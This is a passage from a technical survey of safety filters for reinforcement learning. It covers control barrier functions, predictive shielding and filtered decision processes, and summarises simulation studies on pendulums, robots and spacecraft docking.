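A barrier function makes the intervention gradual, and it needs no grid if somebody can find the right formula. The formula is a function h(s) that is zero or positive exactly in the safe set. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system cannot leave the set if h is not decreasing wherever h = 0. That condition applies only at the boundary. Some later versions required that h never decrease at all, which is much too strict, since the car could then never use up any of its spare distance. The modern condition lets h decrease, but more slowly as it approaches zero:

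dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = κh. In that case the derivative of h·exp(κt) is (dh/dt + κh)·exp(κt), which is never negative, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−κt).

The margin can shrink towards zero but cannot pass it.

For the car, take h = d − v²/(2b). The distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a, so dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the condition becomes

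a ≤ b(κh/v − 1).

At 20 m and 12 m/s, with κ = 1 per second, the highest acceleration allowed is −2.67 m/s². The filter starts to brake moderately when a perfect filter would still allow −0.30 m/s², but this avoids most of the lurching.

For systems of the form ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, which covers many vehicles and robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the action. The filter can then project the proposed action aₚ by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably:

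minimise ½‖a − aₚ‖²

subject to ∇h · (f(s) + g(s)a) ≥ −α(h(s)), with a within the actuators' limits.

For the car, the solution is the smaller of the proposal and the limit above, provided the brakes can deliver it. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated such programs on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

The safety theorem, as Ames and colleagues state it, has three premises besides a correct model. At every state in the region considered, some available action must satisfy the inequality. The gradient of h must not vanish on the boundary of the safe set. Finally, the executed action must be a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, so a small change in the state never causes a disproportionate change in the action. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016)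 gives conditions under which the quadratic program meets the last premise.

The derivation also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real controller holds each action for a short time Δt. Hsu and colleagues therefore require α(h) < h/Δt, which for the car's half-second steps means κ < 2. If κ = 3 instead, the car's limit at 20 m is exactly +2 m/s², so the filter passes the policy's proposal, and half a second later the car can no longer stop in time. The stricter condition still neglects small changes in the rate during a step, so engineers usually add a buffer.

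Most of the work is in finding h. If a designer had chosen h = d, its rate of change would be −v, which no acceleration can alter at that instant, so the program would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe a remedy that uses higher derivatives of h. For the car, this means limiting the speed to a fixed multiple of the distance, such as v ≤ 0.6d. But if the car reaches this limit at 12 m/s, it has to brake at 7.2 m/s² to stay within it, and its brakes deliver only 5 m/s².

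h itself has to account for the limits of the brakes. Ames and colleagues suggest choosing an evasive manoeuvre and defining h(s) as the smallest margin that occurs during the manoeuvre when it starts from state s. For full braking, this gives d − v²/(2b), the formula used above. Most systems have no such formula, so the filter has to simulate the manoeuvre and differentiate the result, which requires a lot of computation when there are many variables. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (2025) offers a closed-form solution for barrier functions of this type. If polynomials describe the system, a program can also search for a polynomial h, although the resulting safe set may be smaller than necessary. There is no general method for constructing h, and Hsu and colleagues regard finding one as an open problem.

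### Joining a barrier function to a learner

To combine such a filter with a model-free learner, Cheng and colleagues write the next state as f(s) + g(s)a + D(s). The engineers supply f and g, and D is everything the model leaves out. The program estimates D with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a best estimate μ(s) and a standard deviation σ(s) for each state. The standard deviation is large where few measurements are nearby.

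Since this version works in discrete steps, the barrier condition becomes h(s′) ≥ (1 − η)h(s), with η between 0 and 1. The filter looks for the smallest correction c to the proposed action:

minimise ‖c‖ + Kε

subject to h(f(s) + g(s)(aₚ + c) + μ(s)) − kσₕ(s) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε, with aₚ + c within the actuators' limits.

Here σₕ is the uncertainty in h that results from σ, and k is the number of standard deviations the filter guards against. The slack ε lets the program return an answer even when no action meets the condition. K is around 10¹², so the program uses slack only when necessary.

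Cheng and colleagues add past corrections to later proposals so that learning continues from the executed actions. If the policy proposes +2 and the filter corrects it by −2.3, a second neural network learns to supply the −2.3 in similar states. In the next round, the combined proposal starts near −0.3 and needs little further correction. After each episode, the algorithm updates the policy, the second network and the Gaussian process. Errors in the second network cannot make the system unsafe because the filter always acts last, but the proof about performance may no longer hold.

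By their theorem, the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ if the program never needs slack. If it needs some slack, up to a limit, the system stays in the slightly larger set where h ≥ −ε/η. With k = 2 the probability is 95%, but Cheng and colleagues state the error bound for a single state, while the proof requires it to hold at every state the system visits. If the errors at different steps were independent, the chance of a 95% bound holding throughout 100 steps would be only 0.6%. Errors at neighbouring states are usually similar, so the true figure is probably much higher, but the theorem does not give it.

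The tests were simulations. In one, the learner had to balance a pendulum within 1 radian of upright, using a model that overstated its mass and length by 40%. Two standard algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, left the safe region by a wide margin while learning. With the filter, neither ever left it, and both learned faster. By the end of training, the filter had stopped intervening.

In the other test, the learner drove the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tried to save fuel, while the filter enforced a gap of 2 m. The learner had a crude model of its own car and an inaccurate one of the drivers around it. Almost every trial without the filter included collisions, even late in training. With the filter there were no collisions, even though filtered DDPG never learned to drive efficiently in this test.

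### Keeping a backup plan

Predictive filters need only a small safe set, such as the states in which the car is standing still before the wall, and a way of reaching it, so they avoid the search for a large one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) gives the simplest version. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, then the fallback controller from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the simulation reaches the small safe set, called the terminal set, without a failure, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise it executes the fallback.

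The proof is by induction. Suppose that the fallback can bring the system safely to the terminal set from its current state. If the proposal passes the check, the same is true of the next state, because the filter has just simulated that recovery. If the proposal fails, the system takes the next step of a recovery that already works. Either way a recovery exists at the next step, so if the system starts in the terminal set, it always has one. The proof requires an exact model, accurate perception and no disturbance.

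Each check takes time proportional to N. If the computer runs out of time, it can count the check as failed, and the proof still holds. However, a short horizon reduces performance. The car needs 2.4 seconds to stop from 12 m/s. With a two-second horizon, the filter would reject any action that left the car moving faster than 10 m/s, even a kilometre from the wall.

The fallback needs no proof outside the terminal set because the filter tests it at every step. Bastani trained a fallback with reinforcement learning for a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. He also used a model-based method to train the main policy, so the experiment did not test model-free learning. Over the 200 steps used in training, the main policy was safe without a filter, and adding one only reduced its reward. Over 1,000 steps, the unfiltered policy's share of safe states was close to zero,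 while the filtered policy was safe throughout. A version that used only the terminal set, without the learned fallback, was just as safe but hardly moved. One step of the method relies on a polynomial approximation of the cart's motion, and Bastani acknowledges that the formal guarantee does not cover such approximations.

To allow for disturbances, the check simulates a set of states instead of one. This forward-reachable set contains every state that could result from the proposal and the fallback under any disturbance in the assumed range. If the brakes deliver 4 to 5 m/s², a car that starts braking at 12 m/s could stop anywhere between 14.4 and 18 m ahead, and that whole interval must lie before the wall. For complicated systems, programs enclose the set in a simpler shape, such as an ellipsoid. The enclosure can only be too large, so the check stays valid but becomes more conservative.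 Because the computation covers only one starting state and one fallback, it works in far more dimensions than a grid that has to cover all states.

Hsu and colleagues apply the same argument to a robot in an unmapped building. The filter passes an action only if the robot could then brake to a stop inside space its sensors have already found to be free. The robot needs no map, but the proof assumes that free space stays free, so nothing else may move.

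Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, replace the fixed fallback with a new plan at every step. Their filter solves

minimise ‖a₀ − aₚ‖ over all plans a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁

subject to sᵢ₊₁ = F(sᵢ, aᵢ), with s₀ the current state, every state and action within its limits, and sₙ in the terminal set.

The filter then executes a₀ and solves the problem again at the next step. If the policy's proposal can begin a safe plan, a₀ equals the proposal. If no full-length plan ends in the terminal set at the next step, the filter looks for a plan one step shorter. One must exist if the model is exact, because the rest of the previous plan is one. In the worst case, the system follows that plan to its end, where a simple controller takes over.

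With an imperfect model, the system drifts from its plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the limits increasingly over the predicted steps. The reduction at step i is a fraction θ(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹), where r describes how much of a deviation remains after one step of feedback. In their example, with θ = 0.02 and r ≈ 0.995, the reduction is 2% at the first step and 38% at the twentieth. This shrinks the terminal set from 30 degrees on either side of the pendulum's resting position to less than 19.

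They prove that for any amount of tightening, the filter can tolerate model error up to some bound. If the actual error stays below that bound and the first problem has a solution, the system obeys its limits at all times with a chosen probability. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they state explicitly that the error bound must hold at every step at once. But the theorem does not specify how small the error must be, and in their example they chose the constants by trial in simulation. In that example, a learner had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of motion, and never broke the limit.

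Later work has combined backup plans with Gaussian processes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) starts from an uncertain model and accepts a state if the fallback can return the system to a known safe set with high probability. It sets a risk limit for each step and uses it to derive a limit for the whole run. Checking the fallback at every step takes up most of the training time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods that learn the dynamics generally still need a rough model, an initial safe set and a backup controller, and that Gaussian processes scale poorly.

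### What the filters share

Hsu and colleagues show that one theorem covers all these designs. Every filter contains a fallback, a monitor that tests actions, and a rule for intervening. The monitor may approve an action only if, from every state that might follow, the fallback could keep the system safe. The rule must ensure that whenever the monitor would approve the fallback's own action, it also approves the action executed. If the monitor would approve the fallback's action at the start, the system stays safe forever under every policy. The filter might never use the fallback, but the fallback always remains available. Even the barrier function has an implicit fallback, the action that increases h fastest.

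A monitor still satisfies the theorem if it sometimes rejects safe actions, but not if it sometimes accepts unsafe ones. Designers can therefore save effort by being conservative, and most of the differences between the filters come from where their designers chose to be conservative.

| | Reachability | Barrier function | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in advance | Compute V on a grid of all states | Find h and prove that it is valid | Find a terminal set and a controller for it |
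| Work at each step | Look up V for the possible next states | Solve a small quadratic program | Simulate a fallback or optimise a plan |
| Restriction of the policy | The least possible | Depends on h and α | Depends on the fallback, horizon and terminal set |
| Disturbances | Part of the game from the start | Need an extra margin in the condition | Need forward-reachable sets or tighter limits |
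| When no action passes | Execute the action with the highest V | The program has no solution unless it includes slack | Follow the last valid plan |

For the car at 20 m, the limit on acceleration varies with the filter and its settings. Reachability allows accelerations up to −0.30 m/s², as does a predictive filter with full braking as its fallback and a long enough horizon. If the fallback brakes at only 4 m/s², the limit drops to −2.59 m/s², about the same as for the barrier function with κ = 1. In traffic, the assumed disturbance can matter more than the type of filter. If the engineers assume that other drivers may do anything, the filter may allow almost no actions. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype cars that stopped trying to merge into a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead. Assuming that other drivers will probably behave reasonably gives the car more freedom,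 but a collision can occur when one of them does something improbable, even if every assumption in the model holds.

Reachability and barrier functions require most of the effort before the system starts, and that effort grows quickly with the number of variables. Predictive filters shift most of the effort to when each action is chosen. The optimiser may not finish before the motors need a command, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says a filter needs a fallback for failed optimisation, as well as fresh state estimates and feasible corrections.

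An unmodelled gust can leave the system with no safe action, even though the proofs rule this case out. Ames and colleagues point out that a barrier function offers some protection. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the condition dh/dt ≥ −α(h) forces h to rise, and the system returns. This works only if the actuators are strong enough. For the car, h describes the largest safe set, and any state outside it would require more braking than the car has.

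Predictive filters have a similar weakness, since a small model error can leave the optimiser without a valid plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution. They prove that solving it steers the system back towards states where the original problem can be solved, and demonstrate this in numerical examples. The system may exceed its limits during the return, so engineers who rely on this recovery have to set those limits some distance short of physical hazards such as walls.

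## Theorems on whether supervision harms learning, and their tests

Most of the proofs so far concern safety, not performance. Oh and colleagues, however, prove that a perfect filter does not lower the performance a learner can reach in the long run. Many researchers have expected even a good supervisor to hurt learning, because a learner whose actions are often overruled may learn more slowly and settle on a worse policy. Oh and colleagues call this a common misconception. In practice, filters are seldom perfect and training time is limited, so the theorem's usefulness to an engineer depends on how closely a system meets its premises.

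### Where the older view comes from

Some of the evidence comes from safety filters that engineers attach only after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that a policy trained without the filter has learned to control a system that executes every command. Once the filter blocks some of those commands, the policy may keep proposing the same forbidden action, which causes control chatter. The paper recommends training the policy with the filter in place, so that it learns on the system it will later control.

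*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) shows that training with a filter can also go wrong in Q-learning. Suppose that the reward in the braking example counts both time and comfort. Braking at −2 m/s² leaves enough room for a smooth stop and has a return of 6. The projected action, −0.30, has a return of only 4 because full braking must follow it. Suppose also that the learner wrongly estimates a return of 9 for +2. The car never executes +2, so no data correct the estimate. The learner therefore keeps proposing +2, the filter replaces it with the nearest safe action, −0.30, and the car gets a return of 4, although the safe action −2 would have given 6.

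Gros and colleagues recommend dropping the projection and choosing the action with the highest Q-value among the safe ones, which here is −2. The learner must apply the same restriction when it computes max Q(s′, a′) in its updates, or the false value of 9 will spread to earlier states. They do not estimate how much projection reduces the return, since this depends on the problem.

The learner can also avoid the error by recording the action it proposed. The estimate for +2 then falls to 4, which is what the car earns when the policy proposes +2, and the learner comes to prefer −2. The supervisor is now part of the environment that responds to the learner's proposals. The theorem of Oh and colleagues rests on this idea.

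### The filtered decision process

A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, the reward r(s, a) and the discount factor γ. Oh and colleagues compare two such processes. In the first, the policy must avoid the failure set with probability 1, so it may use only actions that are certain to keep the system in the largest safe set. In the second, the filtered decision process, the policy may propose any action a, and a perfect filter φ turns it into the executed action φ(s, a). The next state then has probability P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)), and the reward is r(s, φ(s, a)).

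The theorem makes three claims about a policy that learns in the filtered process:

1. The system stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
2. If the algorithm converges on every decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, it also converges on the filtered one.
3. A policy whose return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible is also within ε of the best safe policy, provided that it runs through the same filter.

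The first claim follows by induction, as in earlier proofs. The second holds because the filter is a fixed function of the state and the proposal. The filtered process is therefore an ordinary decision process with fixed probabilities and bounded rewards, so the existing convergence proofs apply to it if their other conditions, such as sufficient exploration and suitable step sizes, also hold there. Oh and colleagues list Q-learning with a table of values among the algorithms covered. Most algorithms that use large neural networks have no general convergence proof, with or without a filter, so there are few proofs to apply to them.

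The third claim follows from two properties of a perfect filter. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the best return in the filtered process is at least that of the best safe policy. It also makes every policy safe, so the best return in the filtered process can't be higher than that of the best safe policy, and the two must be equal.

The full proof expresses this with Bellman equations. Let U(s) be the best return from state s using safe actions only, and W(s) the best return in the filtered process. Then

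U(s) = max over safe a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′) }

W(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) W(s′) }.

The possible outputs of φ in state s are exactly the safe actions, so both maxima range over the same set of actions and the equations are identical. Because γ is less than 1, such an equation has only one bounded solution, so U = W.

Oh and colleagues also prove that every policy has some chance of failure from any state outside the largest safe set. The best safe policy in the theorem is therefore the best of all policies that never fail, so no supervisor that prevents all failures could permit a better one.

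### When the filter is not perfect

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists. Most real supervisors are conservative because the largest safe set is hard to compute, and this can lower the best attainable reward. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide delivers parcels and earns 100 points per delivery, minus 1 point per second. It can drive through a corridor 1 m wide in 20 seconds or take a detour of 50 seconds. Its position error is at most 0.1 m to either side, so it needs 0.8 m and the corridor is safe. A perfect filter allows both routes, and the best policy earns 80 points. A conservative supervisor that allows for an error of 0.25 m to either side requires 1.1 m and blocks the corridor. The best policy then earns 50 points, however long the robot trains.

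The loss depends more on which actions the supervisor blocks than on how many. If it had blocked a third route that takes 70 seconds, the best policy would still earn 80. The proof of the third claim requires only that one best safe policy pass through the filter unchanged. This requirement is much weaker than perfection, but it is hard to check because nobody knows the best policy before training.

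Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, had already used the same two observations to prove a theorem that covers conservative supervisors. Their supervisor replaces each forbidden action with a random permitted one. They show that the best policy in this wrapped environment is the best among those the supervisor permits, which in the delivery example is the policy that takes the detour. Oh and colleagues add the link to the largest safe set, so that the best policy the supervisor permits is also the best safe policy.

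A filter that is too permissive causes a different problem. If the supervisor assumes no position error and the corridor is only 0.65 m wide, the policy may learn to drive through it and eventually hit a wall. The first claim then fails, and the policy's high average reward would not reveal the error.

### Changing filters, unsafe starts and slow learning

The theorem also assumes that the filter and the system do not change over time. Many designs deliberately break this assumption. The filter of Cheng and colleagues revises its estimate of the dynamics after every episode, and *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) presents a method that updates both the monitor and the fallback during learning. The filter might change a proposed action of +2 to −0.30 today and to −0.10 next week, so the policy is learning in an environment that changes. It may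 still learn well, and an update can even raise the attainable reward by making the supervisor less conservative, but the convergence claim doesn't apply until the updates stop. If a predictive filter falls back on a stored plan, its response depends on that plan as well as the current state, so the theorem applies only if the engineers count the plan as part of the state.

Every training episode must start in the safe set. A start that breaks no rule can still be outside that set, like the car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues draw a random starting state, use the predictive filter itself to search for a safe plan from it, and draw again if the filter finds none. In a simulator this takes only computing time. With a physical robot, somebody has to bring the machine to the chosen state, and the filter must also keep it safe on the way there.

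The third claim is about the limit of training, and the theorem doesn't bound how long a learner takes to get close to it. Supervision could speed up learning because the policy wastes no time on crashes and their aftermath. Hunt and colleagues point out that a supervisor makes some states unreachable by blocking every path to them, so the policy has less to learn. But a supervisor can also hide the difference between good and bad proposals. Oh and colleagues leave the speed of learning to future work. The filter must also stay in place after training, since a policy trained with it may come to depend on it.

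### Tests of the theorem

Oh and colleagues tested their method on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, a small two-wheeled robot had to reach a fixed point without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, the robot earned more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to its line, with a wall outside the circle. The robot had 72 sensor readings in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task, far too many to compute a safety value on a grid.

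They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a fallback controller and a neural network that approximates the safety value. From these they built two filters. The value-based filter trusts the network's estimate and switches to the fallback when the estimate is too low. The rollout-based filter is a predictive filter like Bastani's, and passes a proposal if the fallback could then bring the robot practically to a stop within 100 steps. A stationary robot is safe in these tasks, so this check is valid even if the networks are inaccurate. (The fallback had never been trained to stop. It had learned to slow down near obstacles, or to turn on the spot until they were out of sight.)

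The main learning algorithm was soft actor-critic, a widely used off-policy method. It ran with each filter and without one, and an episode ended whenever the robot broke a rule. The experiments also included constrained policy optimization, a form of constrained reinforcement learning. Each method had five runs with different random seeds, each lasting 100,000 steps in the Goal task and 150,000 in the Circle task.

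The robot never broke a safety rule with the rollout-based filter. It sometimes did with the value-based filter, because of errors in the neural network, but less often than with either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, the two filtered policies and the unfiltered soft actor-critic policy earned similar returns. Constrained policy optimization earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only with longer training. In the Circle task, the policy with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and earned clearly more than the others.

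These results fit the theorem but test it only loosely. Neither filter was perfect, and the rollout-based one also rejects safe actions when this fallback could not stop within 100 steps afterward. Nobody knows the return of the best safe policy in these tasks, so the filtered learners can be compared only with other learners. The theorem also can't explain why a filtered policy earned more than an unfiltered one, since removing actions never raises the best attainable return. The unfiltered learner must not have reached the best policy. Oh and colleagues suggest that in the Circle task, pursuing speed kept driving the unfiltered learner into the wall, while the filter concentrated the other learner's experience on useful motion. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoided every obstacle, so the filter had less to prevent.

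The count of zero violations also excludes any that occurred while the filter was being trained. The fallback and the safety value were trained for 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the policies they protected, and episodes in these environments end when the robot violates a rule. Oh and colleagues do not report how many failures occurred during this stage. One failure per thousand steps would make 2,000. Failures in a simulator do no damage, and one filter can serve many tasks in the same environment, so it need not be retrained for each. But training such a filter on a physical robot would move the crashes to an earlier stage of the project. If the filter is trained in a simulator instead, the guarantee depends on how accurately people built the simulator. The rollout-based filter also needs an accurate simulator during operation. In these tests, it made its predictions with the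 same simulator that served as the robot's environment, so they had no model error.

Hunt and colleagues tested their supervisor on four simulated tasks in which the policy learned from images. Before training, they taught a separate network to locate the objects that mattered for safety, using a single picture of each object and one background. The standard on-policy algorithm PPO took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions per task without the supervisor and none with it (medians of at least four runs). Adding the supervisor left the final reward about the same in three tasks and raised it from 529 to 967 in adaptive cruise control. In one of the three, the robot collected rubbish for points, and hitting an obstacle made more rubbish appear, so a policy could gain by crashing and then cleaning up. The supervisor prevented this, but PPO did not learn the task well with or without it.

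### Action aliasing

Action aliasing, which gives proposals of 0, +1 and +2 the same return in the braking example, is a problem for algorithms that improve a policy in small steps. Most algorithms for continuous actions are of this kind. They train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates Q, the return of each action. If the actor always proposes one definite action π(s) in a given state, its parameters θ move in the direction

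E[ ∇θ π(s) · ∇a Q(s, a) ],

which combines the effect of the parameters on the action with the effect of the action on the estimated return. A policy that proposes +2 finds that +1.9 and +2.1 have the same return as +2. The slope is zero and the policy stays where it is, although −2 would earn more. The third claim of the theorem still holds, since the best policy is available and −2 has the highest value. The learner just has no slope to follow towards it.

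When actions have several variables, the critic can still learn some differences between unsafe proposals. Suppose the car can also steer, and the safety limit applies only to acceleration. The critic can still compare steering angles, even though it can't distinguish between excessive accelerations. In general, all unsafe proposals on a line perpendicular to the edge of the safe range become the same action. At a corner, where two limits meet, all the proposals in a wedge become the same action.

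Hunt and colleagues chose random replacement partly for this reason. If the safe choices were −5, −2 and −0.30, with returns of 1, 6 and 4, an unsafe proposal would earn 3.7 on average, less than the 6 for proposing −2, so the learner would have a reason to avoid unsafe proposals. However, the unsafe proposals +1 and +2 would still have the same average return, so a policy far outside the safe range would have no gradient back toward it.

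### Part of the environment or part of the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of including the filter in training. The first treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the filtered decision process, so the critic rates proposed actions and the learning algorithm needs no changes. The second makes the filter the last layer of the policy, so the critic rates executed actions and the algorithm calculates how the executed action changes with the proposal. Both need the set of safe actions to be convex (without dents or gaps), so that each unsafe proposal has a single nearest safe action.

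Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best attainable return is the same in both cases, because any safe behaviour possible in one is also possible in the other. But the learning signals differ. When the filter is part of the policy, the direction of improvement becomes

E[ ∇θ π(s) · M(s) · ∇a Q(s, φ(s, π(s))) ],

where M(s) measures how the executed action responds to a small change in the proposal. Gros and colleagues derived this correction and warned that the direction is generally biased without it. For the braking car, M is 1 while the proposal is below −0.30 and 0 above, since raising the proposal from +1 to +2 changes nothing. For a car that also steers, M keeps the steering part of the signal and deletes the acceleration part.

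Aliasing therefore affects both versions, but not equally. When the filter is part of the policy, the relevant part of M is exactly zero whenever the filter intervenes. When the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic would be flat beyond the limit, but a neural network's estimate usually has some slope. This error can help the policy escape, because the slope may happen to point back towards the safe range.

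The choice makes no difference for algorithms such as A2C, in which the policy draws its proposals at random and the critic rates only states. Both versions then perform the same calculation, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that they produce identical policies after every update if they start from the same point.

### Penalties and their effect on four tasks

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared size of the correction, w(a − φ(s, a))², where designers choose the weight w. With w = 1, the braking example becomes:

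| Proposed acceleration (m/s²) | Executed acceleration (m/s²) | Return without penalty | Penalty | Return with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| −0.30 | −0.30 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 4 | 0.09 | 3.91 |
| +1 | −0.30 | 4 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| +2 | −0.30 | 4 | 5.29 | −1.29 |

The returns now fall steadily as the proposals become more extreme, so a policy at +2 has a gradient toward less extreme proposals. In theory the penalty does not lower the best attainable return, because the best safe policy can propose its safe actions directly without being penalized. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues make the same argument but add that in practice the penalty's weight affects what the policy learns, and that nothing guarantees the final policy will propose only safe actions.

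When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward does not help, because M still removes its signal. Earlier researchers instead added the distance between the proposed and executed actions directly to the policy's loss. This pulls proposals back to the edge of the safe range but no further, and it does not account for later corrections. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that learns the total future penalty for each proposed action. The critic's signal bypasses M and can move the policy into the interior of the safe range.

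They tested all these versions on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a point past obstacles to a goal, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. The table gives mean test returns (higher is better) for TD3, an algorithm whose policy proposes one definite action in each state. For the three versions with a remedy, it gives the return at the best of four weights. The last column compares the computing time of the two versions without remedies.

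| Task | Filter in environment | Same, with penalty | Filter in policy | Same, with distance term | Same, with second critic | Computing time, policy ÷ environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

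Without remedies, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse in three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the penalised environment version in all four. The second critic did best in tasks such as balancing, where the actions that improved performance also improved safety. In the navigation task, an obstacle always stood between the start and the goal, so the best safe actions lay at the edge of the safe range and the simple distance term was enough. These comparisons are rough because each average comes from only seven training runs, the navigation returns had a standard deviation of about 20, and choosing the best weight after seeing the results favours the versions that have a weight.

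The A2C results show more clearly how far a learner can end up from the theorem's limit. On the pendulum task without a remedy, A2C's mean return was −177, and the filter was still correcting the policy 170 times on average. With the distance term and the same filter, the mean return was −7. The filter kept the pendulum safe and permitted the same best policy in both cases, but A2C remained far from that policy without the distance term.

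The weight of the penalty matters too. With the filter in the environment, a weight of 0.5 improved A2C's pendulum return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. In the navigation task, every weight made A2C worse. At a weight of 2, its return fell from −19 to −56 and the number of corrections rose from 57 to 100, though the penalty is meant to reduce them. TD3 on the pendulum needed almost no corrections even without the penalty, and a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5.

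The version with the filter in the policy takes between 3 and 12 times as long to train because the program must differentiate the projection at each update. The slowdown is smallest in the navigation task, where the filter only checks whether an action lies in a given set. In the other three tasks, it must check that every state the disturbances could lead to lies in the safe set. The extra time applies only to training, since both versions run the same filter afterwards. Markgraf and colleagues recommend the environment version as a strong starting point, particularly where a suitable weight is hard to find, and the policy version where the gain in performance justifies the computing time.

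## Simulation studies that compare ways of supervising

Most of the tests described so far compare a supervised learner with an unsupervised one. An engineer also has to choose a type of supervisor, decide what to tell the learner after a correction, and check whether the trained policy can act safely without the supervisor. Simulation suits these questions because researchers can train hundreds of policies under the same conditions, and crashes do no real damage.

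### Comparisons that favoured the safe method

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) report in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* that when they tried to replicate published studies from the original source code, almost all of the improvement credited to the safety method disappeared once both learners faced the same problem. Some comparisons had restricted the starting states for the safe learner only, so the ordinary learner had to cope with a wider range. Others had let the simulation continue after a crash, so the ordinary learner had to learn recoveries that no real machine could make. Others had tuned the algorithm's settings for the safe learner but kept the defaults for the ordinary one. Many studies also reported a single random seed, which makes it easy to pick a lucky run. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends at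 least five.

Their own pendulum test shows that an even comparison can change a result. They took the starting states and the limit of 1 radian from Cheng and colleagues, whose filter had made two standard algorithms learn faster, but they ended each episode at the first violation. After training with the algorithm PPO, policies trained without a supervisor averaged 987 points out of 1,000, and those trained with one averaged 988. The supervisor gave no advantage in final performance, though a supervisor still prevents failures during training. This does not refute the earlier result, since the algorithms and the supervisor were different.

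### Testing with the supervisor switched off

Hamilton and colleagues ran an ablation study, which removes the parts of a system one at a time to see what each contributes. They trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 configurations, on the pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions. They used PPO, which is on-policy, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which is off-policy. In the docking tasks they compared four supervisors, which combined each way of intervening (replacement or projection) with each way of finding the safe set (using a formula or simulating a fallback controller). They tested every finished policy with the supervisor on and off.

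In the docking tasks, a 12 kg spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another spacecraft and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The main safety rule is a speed limit that falls from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

PPO policies were trained in two dimensions with the supervisor that simulated a fallback and intervened by replacing actions, and without a penalty for interventions. They docked in 92% of test flights with the supervisor on and 34% with it off, so they had come to depend on it. The supervisor corrected an average of 137 of the 483 steps in a flight. Without it, the spacecraft broke a speed limit on 148 of 176 steps. This suggests that the policies had learned to approach the target fast and rely on the supervisor to brake.

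In three dimensions, policies trained with the same supervisor and a penalty for interventions docked in 89% of flights with the supervisor on and 92% with it off. The supervisor intervened only about once in a thousand flights. In two dimensions, however, the docking rate of penalized policies still fell from 73% to 46% when the supervisor was off. The penalty for relying on it was small, since each intervention subtracted 0.001 points and docking added 1, so the average flight's 108 interventions subtracted only 0.11. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of larger penalties to future work. They found that policies sometimes become dependent on the supervisor, and that the random seed partly determines whether they do.

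The table shows the PPO policies trained with a penalty for interventions. The last column gives the number of steps per flight on which the spacecraft broke a speed limit when the supervisor was off.

| Task | Intervention | Safe set from | Docked, supervisor on | Docked, supervisor off | Speeding steps, supervisor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | Replacement | Formula | 88% | 89% | 1 |
| 2D | Replacement | Simulated fallback | 73% | 46% | 148 |
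| 2D | Projection | Formula | 93% | 80% | 153 |
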